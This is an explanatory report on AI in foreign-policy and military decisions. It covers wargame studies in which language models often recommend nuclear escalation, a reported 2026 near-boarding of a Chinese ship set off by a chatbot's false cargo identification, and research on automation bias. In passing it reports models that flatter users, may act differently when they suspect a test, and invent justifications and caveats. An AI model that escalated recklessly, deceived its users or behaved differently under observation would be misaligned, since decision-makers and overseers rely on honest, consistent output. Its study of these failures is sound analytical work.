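GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 experiments, so its results give some idea of how much the set-up matters.

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's task | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Lead a country with 12 to 20 turns to win | 100% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a real country, with no score | Under 2% of answers |
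| Touchent | Advise a country that expects to win and can't suffer retaliation | 93% to 100% of answers |

Payne's rates are not comparable with the others because a game gives a model many chances to use a weapon, and because they also include some threats. The last two rows are almost at opposite extremes. Both record single answers from a model acting as an adviser, so a difference in role can't explain the gap. The order to win and the absence of retaliation are likelier causes. Touchent also presented the problem as an academic game, because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. A launch rate from such a game is therefore weak evidence of what the same model would tell a defence minister considering a real strike.

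Rivera and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by telling their models that the actions would have real-world consequences. Such a statement may not work on newer models, whose output sometimes includes suspicions that they are being tested. A model that treats a crisis as a test might act more cautiously than it would in real use, or more recklessly, on the assumption that nobody will get hurt.

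The models in these experiments are older than the best ones now in use, and their successors may behave differently. Governments also add their own instructions, documents and tools. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each complete system separately, because their results apply only to the basic models.

### Can users make the advice calmer?

Two researchers at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, believe the alarm about escalation is premature. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the peaceful version of Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B. They chose this small model as a hard case because its developers had done little to make it avoid harmful answers.

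Elbaum and Panter first lowered the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. At the standard setting of 1.0, the average escalation score was 6.37. Near zero it was 3.33, or 48% lower. They then returned to the standard setting and changed the instructions. In the original game, the model had to write down its private thoughts before it acted. Elbaum and Panter asked it to write about de-escalation in particular. The score fell by 57%, to 2.76, and the model stopped using nuclear weapons. Giving the model a short summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8%.

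This is good evidence that careful users can change what a model recommends, at least for one small model over ten runs of each version, but weaker evidence that they can improve the advice. The experiment measured escalation, not whether countries achieved their aims, so a country that disarmed during an invasion would score very well. A model that recommends restraint when the user asks about restraint may also be showing something close to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. An official who wanted a strike could presumably write a sentence that pushed the model toward recommending one. Lowering the temperature makes the answers more alike, so an official who asks five times may mistake a tendency of the model for a well-supported conclusion.

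### Simulations as an aid to thinking

In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay argues that a language model can be useful in preparing for a crisis even if it isn't a good adviser. He gives a model material on doctrine, past crises and wargames, then runs a scenario, such as a war over Taiwan in 2030, hundreds of times. He does this to map the ways a war might escalate, not to predict which one it will take. In his simulations, countries tend to use nuclear weapons first when they are about to lose a conventional campaign, rather than when the state itself is collapsing. The strikes are usually limited, and the war most often ends in stalemate or bargaining.

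Keay adds that exercises with human players led him to similar conclusions. But he had used lessons from such exercises to build the simulations, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two were independent. Still, a planner who had considered only all-out nuclear war might learn something from a few hundred stories in which the war stopped short of it.

Panda and Reddie object to calling games played only by language models "wargames". They argue that a wargame is meant to show how people judge a situation under pressure, and that a game without people provides data only about the models. They would rather use language models to write scenarios, answer players' requests for information, suggest how an adversary might respond and sort through hundreds of pages of notes afterwards.

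Some organisers already combine human and AI players. In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report on an Arctic defence wargame, people played NATO members and an AI played Russia. The designers gave the AI weighted priorities and limits that they thought Moscow would have, and let it choose its own moves. It kept up enough pressure to affect the human players' decisions. That makes it a useful opponent to practise against, but the players learned about Russia only to the extent that the designers' weights were right.

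### What the tests leave out

Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, screened 79,954 records of research on AI and related fields, mostly by title and abstract. They found 12 papers that evaluated AI for foreign policy. Seven used strategy games such as *Diplomacy* and *Civilization*, and the other five dealt with real-world statecraft. Their search missed at least one study, Payne's, which appeared two months before their cut-off date. Governments may also run secret tests. But even several times as many papers would be few for a technology already in use.

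Most existing tests reduce diplomacy to a short list of moves. Jensen and colleagues gave models one way to show restraint in a crisis and four ways to escalate. The models could not choose to consult allies, send a private message or ask for more information. In a small rerun, the researchers let the models reject the list and propose something else. The models did so in 12 of 64 answers on escalation and 14 of 24 on arms control, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Pozniak and Sania add that tests seldom cover whether an agreement would last or how negotiators build trust in person. Governments are least willing to publish the records that could make the tests more realistic.

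There are also no agreed correct answers to score models against. Nobody can say whether making a nuclear threat in 8% of answers is too often or too rarely, because experts disagree about when such a threat is wise and there are hardly any historical cases to check. Pozniak and Sania therefore propose testing models on narrower tasks instead of asking whether they are good at foreign policy. If a model drafts options for a minister, for example, reviewers can check whether the options are legal, whether they include peaceful ones and whether the draft sets out the downsides of each. If it looks for signs of escalation, they can count its false alarms and measure its calibration.

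They also want researchers to compare officials alone, models alone and the two working together. None of the experiments by Rivera, Payne, Jensen and Touchent included a person who read the model's recommendation and then had to decide.

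## How a machine error becomes an official intelligence report

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because a chatbot had made a mistake about its cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

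Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report. They called off the boarding after finding that the analyst had produced the report with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

### What rests on unnamed sources

CNN relied on anonymous sources for its report, which Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes at length. Four sources described the plan to intercept the ship, but only two described the preparations to board it. One of those two and another source said planes were in the air.

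The most quoted phrase, that the report "almost started a war", comes from a single source and is a guess about how China would have reacted. *"Entirely False" Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026) describes a case from late 2025 in which US special forces boarded a vessel in the Indian Ocean and seized Chinese-made components that officials believed were bound for Iran's missile programme. No war followed, but boarding a Chinese ship during a war, over cargo that did not exist, would have been a bigger provocation.

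CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. It also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, according to *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*. Keating adds that no outsider knows exactly how the analyst used the chatbot or how officials discovered the error. It is also unclear whether a supervisor read the report before it went out, or how senior the person who ordered the interception was.

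The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. Central Command did not immediately respond to AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). A few days later, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. They also asked whether there had been other serious, undisclosed failures. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the senators released no evidence of their own. Their letter cites a "public report" of a "potential AI-hallucination", so it does not confirm CNN's account.

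Officials caught the mistake in this case, but one success doesn't show how often human checks fail, because mistakes that nobody catches don't become news stories about close calls.

### How doubt disappears on the way up

US intelligence agencies have written rules on how to express doubt. Intelligence Community Directive 203, first issued in 2007, requires analysts to describe how good their sources are, to explain the uncertainty in their main judgements and to keep evidence separate from assumptions. The 2015 version also ties words to numbers:

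| Expression | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The directive distinguishes confidence from likelihood. Likelihood is the chance that something is true, while confidence depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind the estimate. An analyst with one untested source might judge an attack likely but have low confidence in that judgement. The directive tells analysts not to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

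An honest summary can still lose the uncertainty. Suppose that a claim about a ship's cargo depends on three things: that the intercepted manifest is accurate (90% likely), that the item on it is a certain kind of component (75% if the manifest is accurate), and that the component is for a weapons programme rather than a civilian factory (75% if the first two hold). The chance that all three hold is

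0.90 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.51

Each of the three steps is at least "likely", but the whole claim has only a "roughly even chance" of being true. An editor who sees that each step is likely and writes that the ship is "likely" carrying weapons components overstates the case. The next editor cuts "likely" to shorten the sentence. Nobody has written anything they thought was false, but the commander reads that the ship is carrying components for a nuclear weapon.

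The figures in this example are invented, since nobody has published how sure the analyst or the chatbot was. But a chatbot can remove the doubt at the first step. Unless the user asks for a probability, it may state that the cargo is a particular component, with no caveat for anyone to pass on. A language model can also add a false caveat when it drafts in the style of an intelligence report. It may include a phrase such as "we assess with moderate confidence" because such reports usually contain one, although under the directive those words should record an analyst's judgement.

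Journalists also lose details when they condense a story. A day after CNN's report, The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credited a special operations analyst with discovering that AI had generated the intelligence report. In CNN's version, other officials discovered this by examining the report the analyst had written.

### Why a familiar format is persuasive

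The chatbot then wrote up the finding without adding any evidence about the ship. But according to Schuler, the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence report.

Officers can't recheck every report, so they treat a report's format as a sign of the work behind it. This was reasonable when a report with the right headings, classification markings and cautious phrasing took a trained person some hours to write, because that person would probably have noticed if the evidence was missing. Once software can produce the same document in seconds, the format is much weaker evidence that anyone has done the work.

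The same finding would have looked much less reliable in a chat window. Fortune's *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (2024) reports that the agencies, after years of using the technology, still thought people should treat it like a "crazy, drunk friend". A tip from such a friend might be worth following up, but few commanders would send aircraft because of it. If officials learned of the AI's role only at the end, as CNN reports, the officers who prepared to board the ship did not know that the finding called for this caution.

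Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. The term may fit the analyst, who seems to have passed on the chatbot's answer without checking it against the manifest. It fits the officers less well, because they trusted what they took to be a colleague's work. Training them to be sceptical of machines would not have helped unless the report had been labelled as relying on a chatbot.

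### Losing track of where a claim came from

A companion rule, Directive 206, requires finished intelligence analysis to cite its sources and describe their strengths and weaknesses. The public does not know whether the analyst's report counted as finished analysis or what sources it listed.

Even a full list of sources might not have exposed the error. The report could have cited the intercepted manifest and an open-source shipping record, both genuine and correctly cited, without either mentioning nuclear weapons. The chatbot made the identification by connecting an item on the manifest with a use for it. To find the mistake, a reviewer would have to open each source and check whether it supports that claim. Many readers of a military report can't do this for signals intelligence because they lack the clearance to see the original.

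A reviewer can telephone the analyst who wrote a report and ask, "How do you know it's that component?" The analyst can name the reference book or expert they relied on, unless they copied the answer from a chatbot. In that case they can only ask the chatbot again, and CSET has warned that it may make up a justification. A saved record of the question, the documents the system retrieved and its full answer would help the reviewer much more.

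The Pentagon's AI principles require systems to be traceable. But CNN found no single standard for verifying AI-generated information, and officials told it that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety rules. A report may therefore pass from an office that records its use of AI to one that doesn't, and the final reader can't tell which practice its author followed.

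### When two reports are really one

Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the *Global Times* that the remedy is the old practice of checking information against several sources. This works only if the sources make errors independently.

Suppose that a source is 80% reliable, meaning that it gives the right answer four times out of five whether a claim is true or false. If a claim is true, the source confirms it 80% of the time, and if it is false, 20% of the time. A confirmation is therefore four times as likely when the claim is true, and it multiplies the odds by four. Starting from even odds, one report gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. A second, independent report multiplies the odds by four again:

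1 × 4 × 4 = 16, so the odds are 16 to 1, and 16/17 ≈ 94%

If both reports come from the same model working on the same data, the second will agree with the first whether or not the claim is true. The second report therefore adds no evidence, and the probability that the claim is true stays at 80%. A commander who counts the reports as two independent sources will believe that the chance of error is about 6% when it is 20%.

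The table adds an intermediate case, in which the second report has a 50% chance of copying the first and is otherwise independent. The last column uses a starting probability of 1%, which is more realistic for unusual cargo.

| Reports confirming the claim | Starting from 50% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 4% |
| Two, independent | 94% | 14% |
| Two, the second a copy half the time | 86% | 6% |
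| Two, from the same model and data | 80% | 4% |

If a cargo is rare, the claim that a ship is carrying it is probably false even when two independent reports support it. Those reports justify checking the cargo list again, but not boarding the ship.

A claim can be copied without anyone noticing. For example, one headquarters publishes a chatbot's finding, another headquarters' software summarises it, and an analyst finds both documents and writes that two commands agree. An analyst might also ask the same chatbot to check its earlier answer. The ship report could have misled readers in a similar way, because it drew on both open-source and signals intelligence, which sound like two confirmations. If both described only the manifest, the chatbot was the only source for the nuclear claim. There is no evidence that anyone misread the report this way.

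Checking one model's answer with a different company's model helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them. A photograph of the cargo, or a person who reads the original manifest, is a better second source than another chatbot.

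### What senior officials say they need

Senior officials seem to understand the value of a source that doesn't depend on AI. In 2024 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, published *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*. It produced the study for the signals intelligence agency (GCHQ) and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for ministers. The researchers asked analysts and national security decision-makers how they would treat "AI-enriched" intelligence (intelligence that AI has helped to produce).

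The decision-makers wanted strong assurance of a system's performance and security before they would act on its output. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They were also more willing to trust an AI-enriched finding when intelligence that they could interpret and that was produced without AI supported it. Their technical knowledge varied greatly, and many participants thought leaders would need a basic understanding of AI before relying on it for important decisions.

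The study concluded that analysts who ignore AI tools may miss patterns in the data and so give ministers worse assessments. But it found that AI adds to the uncertainty already present in intelligence, and that the agency producing an assessment must evaluate the system's error rates itself instead of leaving this to the reader.

These answers record what officials believed they would do, which may differ from what they do with ten minutes to act on a briefing. Their caution also depends on knowing that AI was involved. An official who would demand a second source for a chatbot's finding has no reason to demand one for what looks like an ordinary report from Special Operations Command Pacific.

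### Iraq in 2003 and what AI changes

Intelligence agencies made all these mistakes before they had chatbots. In October 2002, US agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The classified estimate included a dissent on the nuclear question from the State Department's intelligence bureau, but the public version left out much of the doubt.

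Much of the case that Iraq had biological weapons rested on one Iraqi engineer in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who had invented his story of mobile laboratories. His claims reached Washington in about a hundred separate reports, and American intelligence officers could not question him freely. The presidential commission that investigated the failure in 2005 criticised the president's daily briefings because their headlines and repetition made it seem that many sources agreed when there were very few. Another supposed witness to the laboratories was a fabricator. The Defense Intelligence Agency had issued a warning about him, but the analysts who used his claims in the estimate missed it.

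Congress responded by ordering common standards for analysis, which led to Directive 203. So the case for blaming poor practice rather than AI is strong. Jacquelyn Schneider, a wargaming researcher at Stanford and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there were "always" bad intelligence officers who didn't question where their data came from. But she thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of what it is based on.

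AI also makes the process faster. A CNN source quoted by Brittiney V said that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." The Iraq estimate came out five months before the invasion, which gave UN inspectors time to return to the country and officials time to argue over the evidence. That didn't prevent the war, but it gave people a chance to find the errors. When a report sets off an operation against a moving ship, people may have only a few hours to find them.

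The number of reports may matter more than their speed. The Pentagon's AI strategy aims to give three million personnel access to leading models at every classification level. The Pentagon has agreements with at least eight companies to put their technology on classified networks, partly to "streamline data synthesis", according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026). Suppose an office writes 20 reports a day, 2% contain a serious error, and its reviewers have time to check all 20 properly. With AI, the office writes 100 a day, but the reviewers can still check only 20. Even if AI halves the error rate to 1%, the 80 unchecked reports a day will contain an average of four serious errors every five days.

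Weak reports often used to have gaps, clumsy sentences or conclusions that didn't follow, which helped experienced editors spot them and send them back. A language model smooths over these flaws without improving the evidence. It could also help editors by comparing each claim with its cited source and marking those the source doesn't support. But if the office uses the same model to write and check reports, the check may repeat the original mistake, so a report that passes has not been independently confirmed.

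## Experiments and accidents that show when people over-rely on machine advice

The analyst apparently passed on a chatbot's claim about a Chinese ship without checking it. Psychologists began studying this kind of mistake in cockpits in the 1990s. Researchers running experiments know which advice was wrong and can count how often people followed it, but the participants have little at stake. The stakes are real in accidents, but each accident has many causes, and investigators have to work out afterwards what people saw and believed.

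### Why people stop checking

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid to people who did it without one. Those with the aid monitored the task less well. They missed events the aid failed to flag (omission errors) and followed its wrong advice (commission errors), although they could have caught its mistakes by using accurate instruments and their own training.

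The usual explanation for over-reliance starts with effort. Comparing several gauges takes attention, while reading one recommendation takes almost none, so people read the recommendation instead of checking the gauges. Attention also drifts, and people look at the gauges less often after an aid has been right for an hour. They can also feel less responsible for checking when they have an aid, just as people often try less hard when a colleague seems to have the job covered.

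A more accurate aid can make over-reliance worse. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose that an aid gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and that its wary user catches 60 of the errors, so 40 get through. A better aid makes only ten errors, but its user has stopped expecting any and catches two, so eight get through. The better aid is still much safer overall, but its user misses 80% of its errors instead of 40%.

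Checking less is not always a mistake. A check is worth making when

error rate × chance that the check catches the error × cost of the error > cost of the check

Suppose a check takes ten minutes and catches 80% of errors, and an uncaught error takes 50 hours to fix. If the aid is wrong once in 100 times, a check saves an average of 24 minutes of repair work, so it is worth making. If the aid is wrong once in 1,000 times, a check saves an average of 2.4 minutes, which is less time than it takes. When an error could start a war, the check is worth making in both cases. But on ordinary days, when errors do little harm, people get into the habit of not checking, and they may keep to it when an error could do serious harm.

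Sometimes people should leave a task entirely to the machine. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of US Navy pilots, whose manual tells them to keep their hands off the control stick while a catapult launches their F/A-18, because the flight computer does this better than they can. Such reliance can do harm later if people lose a skill they still need. In 2009, ice on Air France Flight 447 led its autopilot to shut off, and the crew stalled the aircraft and crashed into the Atlantic. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports concerns after the crash that highly protective automation had eroded pilots' skills, as well as a separate problem with a confusing flurry of alerts.

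### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

Most early research on automation bias used small American samples and civilian tasks. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft.

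In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then gave an opinion, and participants could keep their answer or change it. Participants read that this adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing it. Horowitz and Kahn randomized whether the advice was right.

They also measured each person's background in AI through quiz questions, familiarity with the subject and experience with such software. The table shows the estimated chance that a person changed their answer after receiving AI advice.

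| Measure of AI background | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a curve in which people who know nothing about AI are wary of it (algorithm aversion), people who know a little overestimate both the technology and their own understanding (automation bias), and people who know a lot rely on it in a more balanced way because they can tell when to question it.

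Switching rates alone can't support those labels. On the combined measure, the most knowledgeable people changed their answers less often than the least knowledgeable, so by this test they would be the most averse. Calling them better calibrated requires knowing whether they changed their answers on the right occasions. Horowitz and Kahn have some evidence of this. Among people who had done poorly in practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background grew. The results for the most knowledgeable people also rest on a small group, because only 25 of the 9,016 participants got both quiz questions right.

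The experiment in large part measured willingness to take advice from anyone. Participants changed their answers most often for a well-tested human analyst, and favored the AI's advice over the human's only when the adviser was still in training. Those who had failed every practice round changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores.

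### West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds, participants could always work out the right answer by comparing the aircraft with a guide.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
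|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The figures in the last row come from a regression that adjusts for differences between the groups in age, sex, practice scores, AI background and trust in AI. They are about twice as high as the figures for following wrong advice because they leave out the trials in which the advice was right. About half the advice was wrong, which gives roughly 796 wrong-advice trials for the public and roughly 258 for the cadets. The public followed the wrong advice in 143 of these trials (18%) and the cadets in 20 (8%).

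The third row is probably weak evidence of algorithm aversion in either group. Each participant did five easier rounds and had a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each, so 702 people should produce about 1,560 trials with AI advice and 236 cadets about 524. The actual totals are close to these, so they seem to include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant from the start. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, read that the AI agreed and kept the same answer would count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

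The cadets' lower rate of following wrong advice is better evidence, though several things besides military training might explain it. The cadets scored 77% in the practice rounds, while the public scored 52%, hardly better than guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, and may well be sensible to take it from an extensively tested adviser. Some of the public's errors would therefore not be over-reliance by Guo and colleagues' standard of an ideally rational decision-maker. The gap between the groups remained after adjustment for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

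The cadets also knew more about AI, averaging 0.41 on the background index against the public's 0.25. But neither AI background nor trust in AI made a significant difference in the regression. If the cadets really are better at resisting bad advice, there is no sign in this analysis that knowing about AI is the reason. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training probably helps but say they cannot prove it. The cadets may simply have tried harder, since the task resembled their future work and earned them a little course credit.

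The timing of the surveys is also a problem, because the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many more people had used a chatbot and seen it make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology. That is true of the task, but knowing about technology may still affect how willing people are to accept an AI's opinion.

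One result suggests that the cadets considered who was advising them. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in training, while the public's rates were almost the same (11.7% and 11.4%). Trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible in general, but in this experiment both advisers were wrong equally often, so the cadets were responding to a reassuring description that had no bearing on accuracy. An official who relies on a supplier's assurance that a product has passed its tests could be in the same position.

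The experiment measured only commission errors. Participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answer, so they could not make an omission error, which is failing to act because the machine gave no prompt. The participants were also cadets, who will start as second lieutenants and are far junior to senior commanders, and the task they practised takes seconds and has a definite answer.

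For serving officers, most of the evidence concerns attitudes. Paul Lushenko's *AI, Trust, and the War Room* (2025) reports a conjoint experiment in the US military, a survey that randomly varies several features of a hypothetical case to see which ones change people's answers. Kahn and colleagues summarise this and an earlier study of cadets by Lushenko and Robert Sparrow as showing that military respondents trust AI in theory but take a conservative view of how people should use and oversee it. The West Point cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits, but more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans. Officers who express such caution in a survey may not act on it when they have one minute to decide.

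### When advice takes longer to check

The cadets could check the AI's advice in seconds by looking at the wings and tail, but a false statement from a language model may take hours to find. Horowitz and Kahn give the example of a model that cites a non-existent article and attributes it to a real author. They also mention that Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, banned answers written by ChatGPT because so many contained subtle errors. A minister who reads that an adversary is bluffing can't test the claim the way a programmer can test code by running it.

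Explanations can give the reader something to check, but Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic or demanding ones can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. Richer displays had a similar effect in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, an American Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the Patriot crew's radar indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply, and fired.

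Patriot's software had classified the Tornado by its flight path and its failure to reply. The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the aircraft's crew had no warning of it. The Patriot battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew knew little about what else was in the air. The British board of inquiry thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the Patriot crew had waited, but the US Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

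On 2 April a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and notified its headquarters. According to a news story in the AI Incident Database, the headquarters then also designated the jet's path as a missile track. The pilot died. The headquarters failed to catch the battery's mistake, perhaps because both belonged to the same Patriot network.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review for the Army Research Laboratory (Hawley, 2007), reports that US Patriot units fired on 11 targets during this phase of the war. Nine were ballistic missiles and two (18%) were friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reports 41,000 coalition flights over the same 30 days. Patriot units therefore shot down only about one in 20,000 coalition flights, but there were so few enemy missiles that almost one in five of the units' targets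 was friendly. As with warnings of rare attacks, a crew that knew the base rate had good reason to doubt any single alarm.

Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's review, worried about the crews' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley agrees that they showed automation bias, but he traces it to decisions that other people had made years before. Developers automated more and more functions without working out what the operators would still have to do. Tests showed that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but training did not cover this. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 made the Army more confident in it. Instructors then drilled crews in routines instead of teaching them to handle surprises, and units put inexperienced people in key positions.

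Patriot officers had trained for 12 years mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

Whether this was a bias in the crews' minds is debatable. Central Command's investigators concluded that the crew who shot down the Tornado had followed existing procedures and the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Kahn and colleagues argue that when procedures require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the cause is a decision by senior officers, not the operator's psychology. Both played a part in the Tornado shootdown, since the crew over-relied on their system as the Army had trained them to do.

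Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita note that in some of the Patriot incidents the system was in a semi-automatic mode, and a person still confirmed the decision to fire on a misidentified target.

### The USS Vincennes in 1988

The Navy's Aegis system also tracks aircraft and guides missiles, but its sailors did more of the identification work themselves. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed nearly 300 people. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compares the ship's data tapes with what the crew remembered.

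The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airfield that military aircraft also used. An operator queried the airliner's transponder and received a single reply with a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used. The reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had to move the query area by hand to follow the airliner. He reported an F-14, and another sailor put that label on the ship's large display. One crew member jumped up and told the captain it was a "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. The captain raised his hand to acknowledge this.

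Shortly before the ship fired, a sailor reported several times that the aircraft was descending towards them, although his own screen would have shown that it was climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air threats could have checked the altitude on his own console, but he passed the report on. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified. The airliner was at nearly 13,000 feet and still climbing when the ship fired its first missile, but several crew members later remembered a figure of about 7,800 feet.

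Navy medical experts thought that stress had led to "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously distort the evidence to fit it. Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, wrote that it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that one more fact would have settled the question, since the aircraft was heading for the ship and had not answered repeated warnings. The investigating officer, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data system.

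The official inquiry doesn't support the claim by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita that Aegis correctly identified a civilian aircraft, or Kahn and colleagues' use of the case as an example of algorithm aversion. Crowe explained that Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type and left that judgement to people. Its data showed the aircraft climbing and contained no military code, but it made no recommendation for the crew to reject. The crew had also begun by trusting equipment too much, when they took one stray transponder reply as proof of an F-14. That reply matched the attack they expected, and they overlooked the correct data showing a climb, which didn't match it.

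| | Tornado, 2003 | Iran Air 655, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| What the equipment showed | An incoming missile, which was wrong | A climbing aircraft, which was right, and one misleading code |
| What the crew believed | An incoming missile | A descending fighter |
| Time to decide | About a minute | Less than a minute at the end, some four minutes after the captain first learned of the aircraft |
| What might have revealed the error | Waiting, or knowing more about nearby air traffic | Looking at the altitude on a console |

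Another American ship, USS Sides, was tracking the same airliner. One of the ship's crew thought the plane was carrying pilgrims to Mecca, and the captain judged that it was no threat to his ship. A calmer reading of the available information was therefore possible, but the Sides was not fighting gunboats at the time and the airliner was not flying towards it.

The Vincennes's captain was in much the same position as a head of government. He usually left the consoles to his operators because he thought they were better at reading them. He relied on an experienced officer, who relied on a sailor who had misread a screen. Crowe considered the captain's reliance on them reasonable, since nobody can recheck every report in a battle.

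### Time pressure and accountability

Horowitz and Kahn found that people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers after AI advice in the harder rounds. This is weak evidence about time pressure, because the harder rounds both gave people less time and hid the aircraft more thoroughly. Someone who can't see an aircraft's tail has a good reason to take advice, however much time they have.

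The two accidents suggest that lack of time matters most when a check is slow. Waiting might have saved the Tornado, but the Patriot crew believed they could not wait. On the Vincennes, the check would have taken a second or two. The crew had too much to attend to and a firm idea of what was happening, so another minute might only have produced more false reports that the aircraft was descending.

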